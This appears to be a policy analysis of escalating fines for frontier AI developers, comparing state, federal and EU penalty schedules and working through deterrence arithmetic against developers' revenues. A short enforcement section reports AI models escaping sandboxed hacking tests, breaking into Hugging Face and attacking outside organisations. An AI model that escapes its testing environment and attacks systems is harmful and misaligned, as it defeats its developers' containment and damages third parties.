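# Escalating Sanctions for Repeated Safety Violations by AI Developers

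## What are escalating sanctions, and why consider them for AI developers?

An escalating sanction is a penalty that grows with the offender's record, so a second violation brings a heavier penalty than a first, and a third may bring a heavier one still. Traffic codes have long set harsher penalties for repeat drunk drivers. Legislators have begun to write the same idea into laws on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, which only a few companies can afford to train.

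AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) counts three American states that have enacted such laws: California, New York and Illinois. The laws are largely similar, and all three rely on transparency, published safety plans and incident reporting. They differ on whether a company's past violations should raise the maximum fine for a new one. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), in force since January 2026, sets the same maximum fine for every violation. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act and Illinois's Senate Bill 315, which both start to apply in January 2027, set a higher maximum from the second violation on.

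### Ways to set a fine

Legislators have several designs to choose from.

- A flat fine has the same cap for every violation, whatever the offender's record. With a cap of $1 million, five violations cost at most $5 million.
- A step schedule has a few fixed levels. With a cap of $1 million for the first violation and $3 million for each later one, five violations cost at most $13 million.
- A geometric schedule multiplies each penalty by a fixed ratio to get the next one: F_n = F_1 × r^(n−1), where F_1 is the first fine, r the ratio and n the number of the violation. If F_1 is $1 million and r is 2, the fifth fine is $16 million and the five together come to $31 million.
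- A daily penalty accrues for as long as the violation continues. At $1,000 a day, a document that arrives 90 days late costs $90,000.
- A turnover-based fine has a cap equal to some percentage of the company's worldwide annual revenue. At 3 percent, a company with revenue of $20 billion risks up to $600 million.

Only the step and geometric schedules base the penalty on the offender's record. A daily penalty depends on how long the violation lasts, and a turnover-based fine depends on the company's size. A statute can combine these approaches. The Illinois General Assembly's *SB0315* and New York's act, for instance, both have a step schedule for most violations and a daily penalty for a developer that operates in the state without filing a registration form. None of the three states uses a geometric schedule.

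The large sums in these statutes are maximums, and all three statutes tie the actual fine to the severity of the violation. A step schedule therefore allows higher fines for repeat violations but does not guarantee them. A New York court could fine a company less for a trivial second violation than for a grave first one. A California court could fine a company more for a second violation if it was worse than the first, as long as the fine stayed under the maximum.

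### When does a fine deter?

The usual starting point is a piece of arithmetic that Polinsky and Shavell (1998), in *Public Enforcement of Law*, trace to Jeremy Bentham in 1789 and, after a long gap, to the economist Gary Becker in 1968. A person or firm weighs what it would gain from breaking a rule against the punishment it can expect. Take a company that cares only about money, and that treats a 10 percent chance of losing $1 million as equivalent to a certain loss of $100,000 (economists call this risk neutrality). It complies when

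b < p × F

Here b is the gain from violation (what the company saves or earns by not complying), F is the fine, and p is the probability of sanction (the chance that the authorities detect, prove and punish the violation). The expected fine is p × F.

In an example from Polinsky and Shavell, a precaution costs $700, the chance of detection is 25 percent and the fine is $4,000. The expected fine is $1,000, so the firm buys the precaution. Any fine above $2,800 would have had the same effect, since a quarter of $2,800 is $700.

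Suppose that an AI developer could save $500,000 by skipping an outside safety test that it has publicly promised to run. The state has a 50 percent chance of finding out, a 40 percent chance of suing if it does, and a 50 percent chance of winning the suit. Although each step has at least a 40 percent chance, the probability of a sanction, p, is only 10 percent. A $1 million fine therefore has an expected cost of $100,000, which is less than the developer saves by skipping the test. To reverse that, the state would need to raise the fine above $5 million, raise the probability of a sanction above 50 percent, or combine smaller increases in both.

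A $4,000 fine with a 25 percent chance of being imposed has the same expected cost as a $10,000 fine with a 10 percent chance, but the larger fine costs less to enforce because it needs fewer inspectors. Becker suggested this trade-off, which makes large fines attractive to any government that has few people able to examine an AI company.

A fine can be too large if the act it punishes does harm but is sometimes worth doing. Polinsky and Shavell set the right fine for such an act at the harm divided by p, the probability of being fined, because a higher fine would also stop acts whose benefits exceed the harm. When the law instead sets a standard that a company can meet, large fines are much less of a problem, because the company can avoid them by complying. But if a court might mistakenly punish a company that did comply, a very large fine pushes companies to overspend on precautions. This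 is a real concern for AI developers because, although their duties are standards of this kind, some are imprecise, such as the duty not to make "materially" misleading statements about risk.

The inequality b < p × F covers only the deterrent effect of the fine. Companies also care about their reputation, their ability to hire and the goodwill of legislators, and for some developers these may matter more than any fine in current law.

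### What the laws require

The duties in the three states are similar enough that Latham & Watkins, in *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), expects existing compliance programmes to need "only modest adjustments" from one state to the next. All three states' duties concern catastrophic risk, which the statutory text in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025) defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion of property damage. The incident must also involve expert-level help with a biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapon, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human supervision, or a model's escape from its developer's control.

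A developer can incur a penalty in four main ways.

1. It fails to publish or submit a required document. The central one is the safety framework (the statutes call it a "frontier AI framework"), in which the developer says how it decides whether a model is dangerous, what it will do about it, how it protects unreleased models from theft and how it responds to incidents. There is also a transparency report for each new model, and a regular summary, sent to the state, of any assessment of the risks from models that the company uses internally.
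2. It publishes a framework and then does not follow it.
3. It fails to report a critical safety incident in time. California allows 15 days, New York and Illinois 72 hours. Where people face imminent death or serious injury, all three states allow 24 hours.
4. It makes a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or about its compliance with its own framework. Statements that were reasonable and in good faith are exempt.

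Illinois adds a fifth: from 2028, a large developer must hire an independent auditor every year to check its compliance.

Each company writes its own framework and the state holds the company to it, but none of this requires the company to build a safe model. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) explains the reasoning behind the California version, SB 53. AI changes so fast that early rules may be bad, but waiting may leave the public exposed. Under this law, the companies, which have much of the technical expertise, design their own safeguards and disclose the evidence for them. Public bodies check the claims, and legislators use what they learn to write better rules later. If that is the plan, a missing document is more than a technicality, because later rules depend on the information it should have contained.

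In each state, only the attorney general can seek the main penalties, and must sue to get them. Reports go to the Office of Emergency Services in California, the emergency management agency in Illinois and, under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, a new office inside the Department of Financial Services. The New York office and the Illinois agency can impose the small daily penalties after a hearing. For larger penalties, someone has to decide that suing one of the richest companies in the world is a good use of the attorney general's staff, and p depends partly on that decision.

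Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* estimates that the law covers about five to eight companies, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. The law defines a frontier developer as one that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. The main penalties apply only to "large" frontier developers, those with revenues above $500 million in the previous year, but smaller frontier developers must still produce transparency reports and incident reports.

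### Why repetition matters

An attorney general who seriously enforces these laws is likely to face the same defendants more than once, because the laws cover few companies and set many deadlines. Under SB 53, a developer must publish a transparency report for every new or substantially modified frontier model by the day of release, and a large developer must include a summary of its risk assessments. A large developer that releases six such models in a year owes six reports, four quarterly summaries on internal use (unless it sets another reasonable schedule), and a yearly review of its framework. It therefore has eleven obligations to meet even if nothing goes wrong with a model. Each release can also tempt it to skip or rush the assessment, since finishing one can delay the launch.

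In a September 2026 dispute, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, said that OpenAI may have violated SB 53 with its latest model releases. According to *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026), the group complained that OpenAI had committed to publishing risk assessments, including for the danger of losing control of a model, and had not done so. This is an outside group's allegation, not a court's finding. But a typical violation of these laws will probably look similar, with a developer releasing a model without publishing something it had promised to publish.

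A skipped risk assessment also has no victim, at least at the time. It resembles Polinsky and Shavell's example of a firm that stores toxic chemicals in a substandard tank, which creates a risk of a spill even though most days there is none. Nobody has been injured, so nobody can sue for damages, and the state learns of the violation only if an employee speaks up, an outsider reads the documents closely or an auditor finds it. This keeps p, the probability of detection, low, and the fine has to provide deterrence that lawsuits by injured people provide in other industries.

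Incident reports will not expose many of these cases either, because the statutes define a critical safety incident narrowly. Most of the definition requires a death, an injury, or a catastrophic risk that has materialized. The one exception covers a model that deceives its own developer, outside a test, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Models broke into outside systems in 2026, but the California law did not apply to the hack involving OpenAI, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). Ziosi expects incidents to become more frequent and more consequential. Even so, most violations a state could count against a developer will concern documents and promises.

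Repetition changes the deterrence condition in one respect: F now depends on how many times the state has already punished the company. Go back to the developer that saves $500,000 by skipping a test and faces a 10 percent chance of sanction. A flat fine of $1 million does not deter it. Nor does a step up to $3 million, whose expected cost is $300,000. A fine that starts at $1 million and doubles passes the necessary $5 million at the fourth sanction, when it reaches $8 million. But the company arrives at that price only after three earlier sanctions, and at 10 percent each, three sanctions take 30 violations on average. A flat fine of $6 million would have deterred it from the start. (A company that plans ahead will also count the dearer fines that each sanction brings closer, so the doubling schedule should bite somewhat earlier than this.)

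On those numbers the flat fine is clearly better, because whoever chose it knew b and p. Legislators know neither, and they may be reluctant to charge $6 million for a first violation of a new law that no court has interpreted. A schedule that starts low and climbs is lenient with a company that made a mistake, but becomes expensive for one that has come to treat the fine as a fee. It also gives every developer a cheap first offence and relies on the state to catch the same company several times. Does a fine that rises with each violation deter more than a well-chosen flat fine?

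## What do AI laws and bills charge for a second violation?

Only two of the laws passed so far, New York's and Illinois's, set a higher fine for a second violation. Both will fine a large developer up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for a second. California's maximum is $1 million, however many times the developer has broken the law. The European Union caps fines at a percentage of the company's turnover, which doesn't rise for repeat violations. The main bills in Congress would fine developers by the day.

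### The three state laws

Counsel Stack's *California § 22757.15* (2026) reproduces SB 53's penalty clause, which is two sentences long and makes no reference to earlier violations.

New York's clause, in the New York State Senate's *Section 1427 Violations* (2026), covers the same failures but has two caps, $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, with no further increase. It also has no look-back period, after which an old violation would stop counting.

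Illinois copied New York's two caps. Its penalties "mirror New York's structure", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Unlike New York, Illinois also requires a yearly independent audit, and Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* lists failure to obtain one among the violations that carry a fine. This requirement may matter for repeat offenders, and the audits should also make the state more likely to find a second violation.

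If a company omitted the same document in all three states, and each attorney general sued and won the maximum penalty, the company would owe a total of $3 million for the first omission and $7 million for the second. California's maximum would be $1 million both times.

### Larger steps that legislators gave up

Earlier versions of these laws set much higher penalties for repeat violations. California's Senate Bill 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, introduced the idea of raising the penalty after a first violation to American AI legislation. The bill capped its main penalty at 10 percent of the market price of the computing power used to train the model for a first violation, and at 30 percent for any later one. For a model trained with $500 million of computing power, the caps would have been $50 million and $150 million.

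These penalties applied to a narrower set of violations than those in the present laws. The violation had to cause death, injury, property damage or theft, or pose an imminent threat to public safety, so a developer that merely published a document late would not have faced them. For qualifying violations, the cap rose with both the developer's record of violations and its spending. No current law ties the cap to both.

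SB 1047 covered new models only if the computing power used to train them cost more than $100 million, so its lowest caps for such a model were about $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a later one. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 with the same two figures as fixed caps. Governor Kathy Hochul reportedly preferred a flat cap of $1 million, as in California. She signed the bill in December 2025 after legislators agreed to amend it, and the amended law has caps of $1 million and $3 million, a tenth of the original amounts.

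A July 2025 draft of California's SB 53 allowed penalties of up to $1 million for a developer's first knowing violation that created a serious risk, and up to $10 million for each later one. The legislature removed the higher cap before passing the bill in September.

New York's cut to its penalties shows that the size of the first penalty can matter much more than the increase for later ones. Under the original bill, one violation could have cost a developer $10 million. Under the current law, a developer would need four violations to risk as much: $1 million for the first and $3 million for each of the next three. The state would have to detect and prove all four.

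### Federal bills that charge by the day

Bills in Congress mostly base penalties on how long a violation lasts rather than on the developer's past violations. The most developed proposal is the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925 (Restrepo, 2026, *The FRONTIER Act Explained*), which Representatives Jay Obernolte (R-CA) and Lori Trahan (D-MA) introduced in July 2026. It provides the text for one part of a broader draft, the Great American AI Act, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*.

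The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) caps penalties at $1 million per violation and counts each day a violation continues as a separate violation. A developer that publishes a transparency report 30 days late could therefore face up to $30 million in penalties. If its next model's report is also 30 days late, the cap is $30 million again.

This works well for a missing document, because the violation ends when the developer produces it. Other violations have no obvious last day. If a developer releases a model without running a test it committed to in its framework, the violation might end on the day of release, or it might continue until the developer runs the test or withdraws the model. With penalties of up to $1 million a day, the end date could affect the total more than any other term in the penalty clause.

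The bill would also expose more companies to fines and let more officials sue them. The main state penalties apply only to large developers, while the bill's penalty would apply to any frontier developer that breaks the transparency and reporting rules. The federal attorney general could sue, and so could any state attorney general who has opted in to receive the developers' incident reports, though a state's case would pause if the federal government sued over the same violation. Both could also ask a court for an injunction ordering the developer to comply. Because more officials could sue, violations should be more likely to be sanctioned than under a law that only one office can enforce.

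The bill sets two other penalties by type of violation. A large developer that operates a frontier model without a current registration would owe $10,000 a day. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* gives a cap of $10 million per violation per day for breaching an emergency order, which the Secretary of Commerce could issue to restrict a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days, so defying one for that long could cost $450 million. Willfully defying an emergency order would also be a crime.

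The bill's closest thing to escalation is the increase from $1 million to $10 million a day. But the increase depends on the danger and on whether the developer defied an order, so a company with no earlier violations would face the same $10 million a day as one with five.

The FRONTIER Act would probably also eliminate the state step schedules. According to the summary, it would bar states from imposing new substantive obligations on AI developers in the areas it covers, a clause aimed at laws such as those of California, New York and Illinois. If Congress passed it soon, the steps in New York and Illinois might disappear before any court had used them.

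Three Senate bills also charge by the day.

Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act on September 24, 2026. *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026) reports that the bill would create a permanent AI Safety Board in the Department of Commerce and allow penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day. As of early October, the Senate had not scheduled a committee vote.

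Warner had introduced a separate bill in July, the U.S. Senate's *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* (2026). It would require companies to give a security centre at the National Security Agency access to a frontier model, including its weights (the numbers a model learns in training), at least 21 days before release. A company that did not would owe at least $100,000 for each day the model was on the market without security guidance from the government. Before suing, the Attorney General would have to give the company seven days to withdraw the model and hand over access. Repeat offenders would get the same grace period, so a company could release a model without giving access, wait for the Attorney General's notice, comply within the week and pay nothing, then do the same with its next model. The sales it lost while the model was off the market might deter it more than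 the fine.

The third bill, proposed by Senator Josh Hawley in September 2025, would make developers submit their most powerful models to a testing programme at the Department of Energy. Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) reports a minimum fine of $1 million per day for noncompliance.

Warner's July bill and Hawley's bill set minimum fines, while the state laws and the FRONTIER Act set maximums. The FRONTIER Act's maximum for a month's delay is $30 million, but a lenient court could impose a small fraction of that. Under Hawley's bill, a month of noncompliance would cost at least $30 million. A company can plan for a minimum fine much more easily, and a modest minimum may well deter more than a high maximum that courts never come close to imposing.

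### The European Union's cap

The EU AI Act caps fines for providers of general-purpose AI models at €15 million or 3 percent of annual worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Faisal, 2026, *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic*). The percentage sets the cap once turnover passes €500 million, so a company with turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million.

Article 101 of the act lets the European Commission, the EU's executive body, impose these fines for intentional or negligent breaches. A provider can be fined for breaching the act's substantive duties, and also for withholding information, supplying misleading information or refusing access to a model that the Commission wants to evaluate. In setting the amount, the Commission must consider the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement, along with proportionality and any commitments the company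 has made.

Article 101 does not list earlier infringements among the factors that decide a fine, although the GDPR, the EU's general privacy law, does. The Commission could perhaps argue that a repeated infringement is a graver one, but even if the courts agreed, the cap would stay at 3 percent.

A fast-growing company may still face a higher cap for a second infringement, because the cap rises with turnover. If its turnover triples between the two infringements, so does the maximum fine, which matches New York's increase for a second violation. A company that stopped growing would face no increase, however often it offended.

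### The schemes side by side

| Law or bill | First violation | Later violations | Daily accrual | Link to company size | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Up to $1 million | Same | No | None | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Up to $1 million | Up to $3 million each | Only for failing to register | None | Applies from January 2027 |
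| Illinois SB 315 | Up to $1 million | Up to $3 million each | Only for failing to register | None | Applies from January 2027; audits from 2028 |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Up to €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher | Same | No, but duration affects the amount | Worldwide turnover | Commission able to fine since August 2026 |
| California SB 1047 | Up to 10% of the model's training compute cost | Up to 30% | No | Compute cost, not revenue | Vetoed in September 2024 |
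| FRONTIER Act | Up to $1 million a day; $10 million a day for breaching an emergency order | Same | Yes | None | Bill in the House |
| Schatz–Warner bill | Up to $250,000 a day | Same | Yes | None reported | Bill in the Senate |
| Warner's July bill | At least $100,000 a day | Same | Yes | None | Bill in the Senate |
| Hawley's bill | At least $1 million a day | Same | Yes | None reported | Bill in the Senate |

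"Link to company size" refers only to the amount of the fine, but several of these schemes also use revenue to decide which companies they cover. The FRONTIER Act, for instance, places its heaviest duties on developers with revenues above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI spending over three years. A company just above those thresholds and one ten times as large would face the same daily cap.

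Fines can increase with a developer's record of violations or with the length of each violation. Suppose a developer publishes a transparency report 30 days late, pays the maximum fine, and does the same with another model a year later. The two fines would be $1 million each in California, $1 million and $3 million in New York, and $30 million each under the FRONTIER Act. Only New York's fine is higher for the second violation, but it is still a tenth of what the federal bill would impose for the first.

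The schemes also differ in how they penalize delay. In California or New York, the maximum fine for one missing report is the same after a day as after six months. A court may treat a long delay as a sign that the violation was severe, but it can fine the developer at most $1 million, or $3 million for a repeat offender in New York. A daily penalty gives the company a reason to publish sooner, but it adds little for brief violations, such as a false statement that the developer corrects the same afternoon. For those, a larger fine for the next violation is more useful.

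A legislature can use both caps and daily charges. New York, for example, could keep its two caps and add a daily charge for late documents, much as it already does for late registration.

### Enforcement so far

New York and Illinois cannot enforce their laws until January. California could have fined a developer at any time in 2026, but no court has ruled on the Midas Project's allegation that OpenAI broke SB 53 three times.

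The EU has moved further toward enforcement, although by early December it had not fined any company under its rules for general-purpose models. Those rules took effect in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them on August 2, 2026. On September 1 it sent information requests about safety, security and copyright to more than 30 AI companies, according to Mills.

Its first formal cases may concern two incidents from that summer. In July, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking abilities in an environment meant to keep them off the internet. According to Faisal, the models exploited vulnerabilities to get out, then broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, through an unpatched flaw. Anthropic disclosed that its Claude model had also reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations.

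In October the Commission asked both companies for more detail, including whether the attacks had hit any organisations based in the EU. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, cites a December 4 Bloomberg report that formal proceedings could open that month or be delayed until January. The Commission publicly confirmed only that it had sent the requests and was assessing the replies.

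A fine is far from certain in these cases. The act exempts research, and both incidents happened during tests. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reported that lawyers were already disputing whether the act covered the incidents when the inquiry became public. People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents might still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. OpenAI may have another argument, because its models broke into Hugging Face in July and the Commission could not fine anyone until August.

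If the Commission wins, the first fine could be far larger than any fine New York or Illinois can charge for a repeat violation. Even the €15 million alternative is about five times their higher cap. A second infringement would fall under the same 3 percent cap, and the Commission would have to decide for itself whether the company's record justified a fine closer to that cap.

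## How do the fines compare with developers' revenues and with the gain from a violation?

California can fine a developer at most $1 million for any violation, which equals about ten minutes of OpenAI's sales. That may still deter OpenAI from skipping a report that costs less than $1 million to write, but it is very unlikely to deter a company from releasing a model a month early.

### Fines measured in hours of sales

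For a developer with $500 million in annual revenue, the level above which the state laws treat a developer as large, a $1 million fine is 0.2 percent of revenue. That equals 17.5 hours of sales, if sales are spread evenly over the 8,760 hours in a year. For a developer with $50 billion in revenue, the same fine is 0.002 percent, or ten and a half minutes of sales.

OpenAI is privately held, so its revenue figure comes from leaks. *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2's disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that annualised revenue was roughly $50 billion at the end of November. Annualised revenue is an informal measure that extends a recent period's sales to twelve months, and OpenAI declined to explain how it calculates the figure. Such figures can be badly wrong. In October, *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than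 previously reported* (Mills, 2026) corrected earlier figures by more than a quarter. An error of that size hardly matters for this comparison, since a $1 million fine equals about ten and a half minutes of sales at $50 billion a year and about seven and a half minutes at $70 billion.

The other companies publish quarterly results, which the table below multiplies by four. In the third quarter of 2026, revenue was $17 billion at Anthropic (Nolan, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, 2026), $127.58 billion at Google's parent company, Alphabet (Xinhua, *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income*, 2026), and $64.60 billion at Meta (Xinhua, *Meta's Q3 revenue rises 26 pct, operating profit falls 37 pct*, 2026). xAI, which makes the Grok models, now belongs to SpaceX, whose revenue for the quarter was $14.6 billion, according to Boucher (*SpaceX Q3 2026*,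 2026).

| Company | Revenue at an annual rate | $1 million fine | $3 million fine | $1 million a day for 100 days | 3% of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer at the $500 million threshold | $0.5 billion | 17.5 hours (0.2%) | 2.2 days (0.6%) | 73 days (20%) | $15 million |
| OpenAI | $50 billion | 10.5 minutes (0.002%) | 32 minutes (0.006%) | 17.5 hours (0.2%) | $1.5 billion |
| SpaceX, including xAI | $58 billion | 9 minutes (0.002%) | 27 minutes (0.005%) | 15 hours (0.17%) | $1.8 billion |
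| Anthropic | $68 billion | 8 minutes (0.001%) | 23 minutes (0.004%) | 13 hours (0.15%) | $2.0 billion |
| Meta | $258 billion | 2 minutes (0.0004%) | 6 minutes (0.001%) | 3.4 hours (0.04%) | $7.8 billion |
| Alphabet | $510 billion | 1 minute (0.0002%) | 3 minutes (0.0006%) | 1.7 hours (0.02%) | $15.3 billion |

A 3 percent fine is always eleven days of sales. The last column assumes that the European Commission would count the whole group's revenue, which makes a big difference for companies that mostly sell things other than AI. SpaceX's AI business had revenue of $7.6 billion in the quarter, about half the company's total. *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company* (Gerut, 2026) lists computing leases and the acquisition of Cursor, as well as Grok, among the reasons for the AI business's growth.

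The EU cap also lags behind a company's growth, because the AI Act bases it on turnover in the preceding financial year. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2025 was $1.4 billion. If it had earned revenue at that pace all year, a fine imposed in December 2026 could not exceed about $170 million, compared with the $2 billion in the table. A fine imposed in 2027 would depend on 2026 revenue. The Associated Press's *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026) reports that this had reached $33.2 billion by September, which would put the cap at $1 billion or more.

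### Why revenue is the wrong yardstick

A developer deciding whether to comply has reason to compare the fine with b, the gain from the violation, rather than with its total sales, which it will collect either way. The comparisons with revenue do make the state fines look absurdly small, and critics of the caps can fairly use them to show that no developer will notice the money.

Alphabet made an operating profit of $40.58 billion last quarter. *OpenAI's Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026) reports that OpenAI made an operating loss of $13.5 billion. If both companies failed to write the same risk report, each would save roughly the same staff time, worth perhaps $100,000. A $1 million fine that was certain to be imposed would cost either company more than it saved, even though Alphabet makes that much in sales in one minute.

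Revenue matters indirectly when a violation lets a developer sell a model sooner, because a developer with more customers gains more. A fine based on turnover therefore tracks the gain fairly well for a rushed release, but poorly for a missing document.

### What a violation might be worth

Developers rarely say what compliance costs them, so the ranges here are rough estimates, and anyone with better numbers should replace them.

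Skipping paperwork such as a transparency report would save a developer an estimated $20,000 to $200,000. This assumes that the report takes one skilled employee between two and twenty weeks, at $10,000 a week including overheads. The saving may well be lower, because much of the work would happen anyway. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53, it said that the law would formalise practices that it "and many other frontier AI companies already follow". A company that already writes these reports for its customers saves almost nothing by withholding them from the public.

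An evaluation costs more, with estimates ranging from $200,000 to $5 million. The low estimate is based on the assumption that five people work for four weeks. The high estimate is based on the assumption that thirty people work for ten weeks and that $2 million goes to computing power and outside testers.

Delay is the main cost of complying. Suppose a developer has promised in its safety framework to finish an evaluation before release, and only that evaluation is holding up the launch. Anthropic's revenue rose by $5.4 billion between the second and third quarters. If all of that growth had arrived a week later, it would have lost about a thirteenth of the increase, or $415 million in sales. That is an upper limit on the cost of a week's delay, because no single model produced all the growth and sales are not profit. Anthropic's adjusted operating margin that quarter was 15 percent, but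 a model that is already trained may earn more than that on additional sales. If one release accounts for 10 to 50 percent of the growth, and the developer keeps between 15 and 50 cents of each extra dollar, it gains about $6 million to $100 million by releasing a week early.

OpenAI's recent revenue shortfall gives a second estimate of the profit lost by delaying a model for a week. Its annualised revenue of $50 billion was about 20 percent below its internal expectations, a shortfall of about $12.5 billion a year, or $240 million a week. Forlini reports that the poor reception of GPT-6.2 was at least partly to blame. If it was the only cause, a popular model would have brought in $240 million more each week, and delaying that model by a week would have cost $36 million to $120 million in profit at the same margins. This estimate is close to the top of the range based on Anthropic's growth.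 It is probably too high, because rivals were improving at the same time.

The advantage over those rivals is the last part of b and the hardest to estimate. Customers who pay by use can leave quickly, and MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026) reports that most of Anthropic's revenue comes from usage, with a smaller share from subscriptions. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, attributes the company's slower growth in the third quarter partly to models that compared badly with OpenAI's. A developer with the best model may also avoid having to cut prices. Price reductions and discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters.

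If a head start of a few weeks let a company with $50 billion in annual revenue win sales worth 0.1 to 1 percent of that revenue from competitors, it would gain $50 million to $500 million in revenue and $7.5 million to $250 million in profit. This partly overlaps with the gain from an earlier release, so adding the two ranges would count some money twice. The company may also gain in ways that never appear as sales. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus as saying that the company will lose to its rivals unless its models can help build their successors. If so, delaying a model used inside the company could slow the development of later models.

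### How large a fine each duty needs

The smallest fine that deters is b divided by p, the probability of sanction.

| What the developer avoids | Assumed gain (b) | Fine needed at p = 10% | At p = 50% | At p = 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing a report | $20,000–$200,000 | $200,000–$2 million | $40,000–$400,000 | $22,000–$220,000 |
| Running an evaluation | $200,000–$5 million | $2 million–$50 million | $400,000–$10 million | $220,000–$5.6 million |
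| Delaying a release by one week | $6 million–$100 million | $60 million–$1 billion | $12 million–$200 million | $6.7 million–$111 million |
| Delaying a release by four weeks | $24 million–$400 million | $240 million–$4 billion | $48 million–$800 million | $27 million–$444 million |
| Losing a head start over rivals | $7.5 million–$250 million | $75 million–$2.5 billion | $15 million–$500 million | $8.3 million–$278 million |

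California's $1 million cap looks adequate for missing reports. A missing report is easy to spot, because the law sets a date for it and anyone can check the company's website, so p depends mainly on whether the attorney general sues. If p is 50 percent, $1 million is more than twice the largest fine needed in the table. If p is 10 percent, it would still deter a company that saved less than $100,000 by not publishing.

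The same cap is too low to deter a developer from breaking the rules to avoid delaying a release. A developer that expected to gain $6 million from releasing a week earlier would still expect to come out $5 million ahead after paying a $1 million fine. More inspectors cannot fix this, because the expected fine would be only $1 million even if the probability of detection were 100 percent.

The higher cap for repeat offenders in New York and Illinois affects a company's decision only when the gain from a violation falls within a narrow range. When p is 10 percent, raising the fine from $1 million to $3 million changes the decision of a company that would gain between $100,000 and $300,000. When p is 50 percent, the range is $500,000 to $1.5 million. That includes the cost of the more expensive reports and the cheaper evaluations, so the higher cap is worth having, but it would not deter a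 release worth tens of millions of dollars.

A daily penalty of $1 million would deter more, but how much more depends on when the violation ends. Releasing early is worth roughly $0.9 million to $14 million for each day gained, so a penalty that ran only for those days would deter almost no developers. If the violation continued until the developer completed the missing evaluation, and that took 100 days, the penalty would reach $100 million. At a 90 percent probability of sanction, the expected penalty would be $90 million, which exceeds most of the estimated range of gains from releasing a week early.

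Only the EU's maximum fine, 3 percent of revenue, is comparable to what a developer could gain by releasing a model earlier. For OpenAI the maximum would be $1.5 billion. A 10 percent chance of that fine is an expected cost of $150 million, more than the table's highest figure for a one-week delay, and a 50 percent chance exceeds every gain in the table. These estimates assume that the Commission would impose close to the maximum on a company that had perhaps hurt nobody.

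The table's row on reports may be too optimistic. Publishing a report costs little when the findings are good. But if an evaluation finds that a model can help someone build a weapon, or that it deceives its testers, a developer that leaves this out saves far more than the cost of writing it down, because it might avoid a delay, a dispute with regulators and the loss of some contracts. The b for an embarrassing report could then be closer to the b for a delayed release, and a $1 million fine would fail to deter violations in exactly the cases the disclosure laws were written for.

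### What a violation costs besides the fine

Defenders of the low caps reply that the fine is only part of the penalty. Customers may leave, investors may sell and injured people may sue. The condition for compliance then becomes

b < p × F + q × L

where L is the loss from these reactions and q is the chance that they happen. They don't require a court judgment. The Midas Project made its allegations against OpenAI public without waiting for the state to prove anything, so q may well be higher than p.

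L can close the gap even if it is small relative to a large developer's valuation. If p is 10 percent, F is $1 million and q is 20 percent, L must be about $30 million to deter a developer that would gain $6 million from a week's head start, and about $500 million to deter one that would gain $100 million. Landymore reports that Anthropic went public at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. A 0.1 percent fall in that valuation is $1.5 billion, or 1,500 times California's maximum fine.

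It is unclear whether investors would react. Anthropic warned them that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, notes that the listed risks also include the reputation of its chief executive, Dario Amodei. A company that tells shareholders its reputation is worth money has some reason to protect it. But investors fear losses to themselves, and Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complains that the filing has little about the risks to everyone else.

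The same investors can also push a developer towards a violation. Shares in CoreWeave, which rents out computing power for AI, fell 12 percent on December 4 after the report of OpenAI's flat revenue. OpenAI is trying to raise $20 billion and hopes to list its shares in 2027. A safety scandal would hurt those plans, but so would another quarter without growth, which is more likely if a model is released late.

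Customers' reactions are just as uncertain. Customers who pay by use can easily leave a developer that breaks its promises. But the complaints about GPT-6.2 that Forlini describes were about how well the model worked, especially for coding. A customer who switches models over coding quality may not care about a missing risk assessment. Hospitals and banks, which have their own regulators, might care more.

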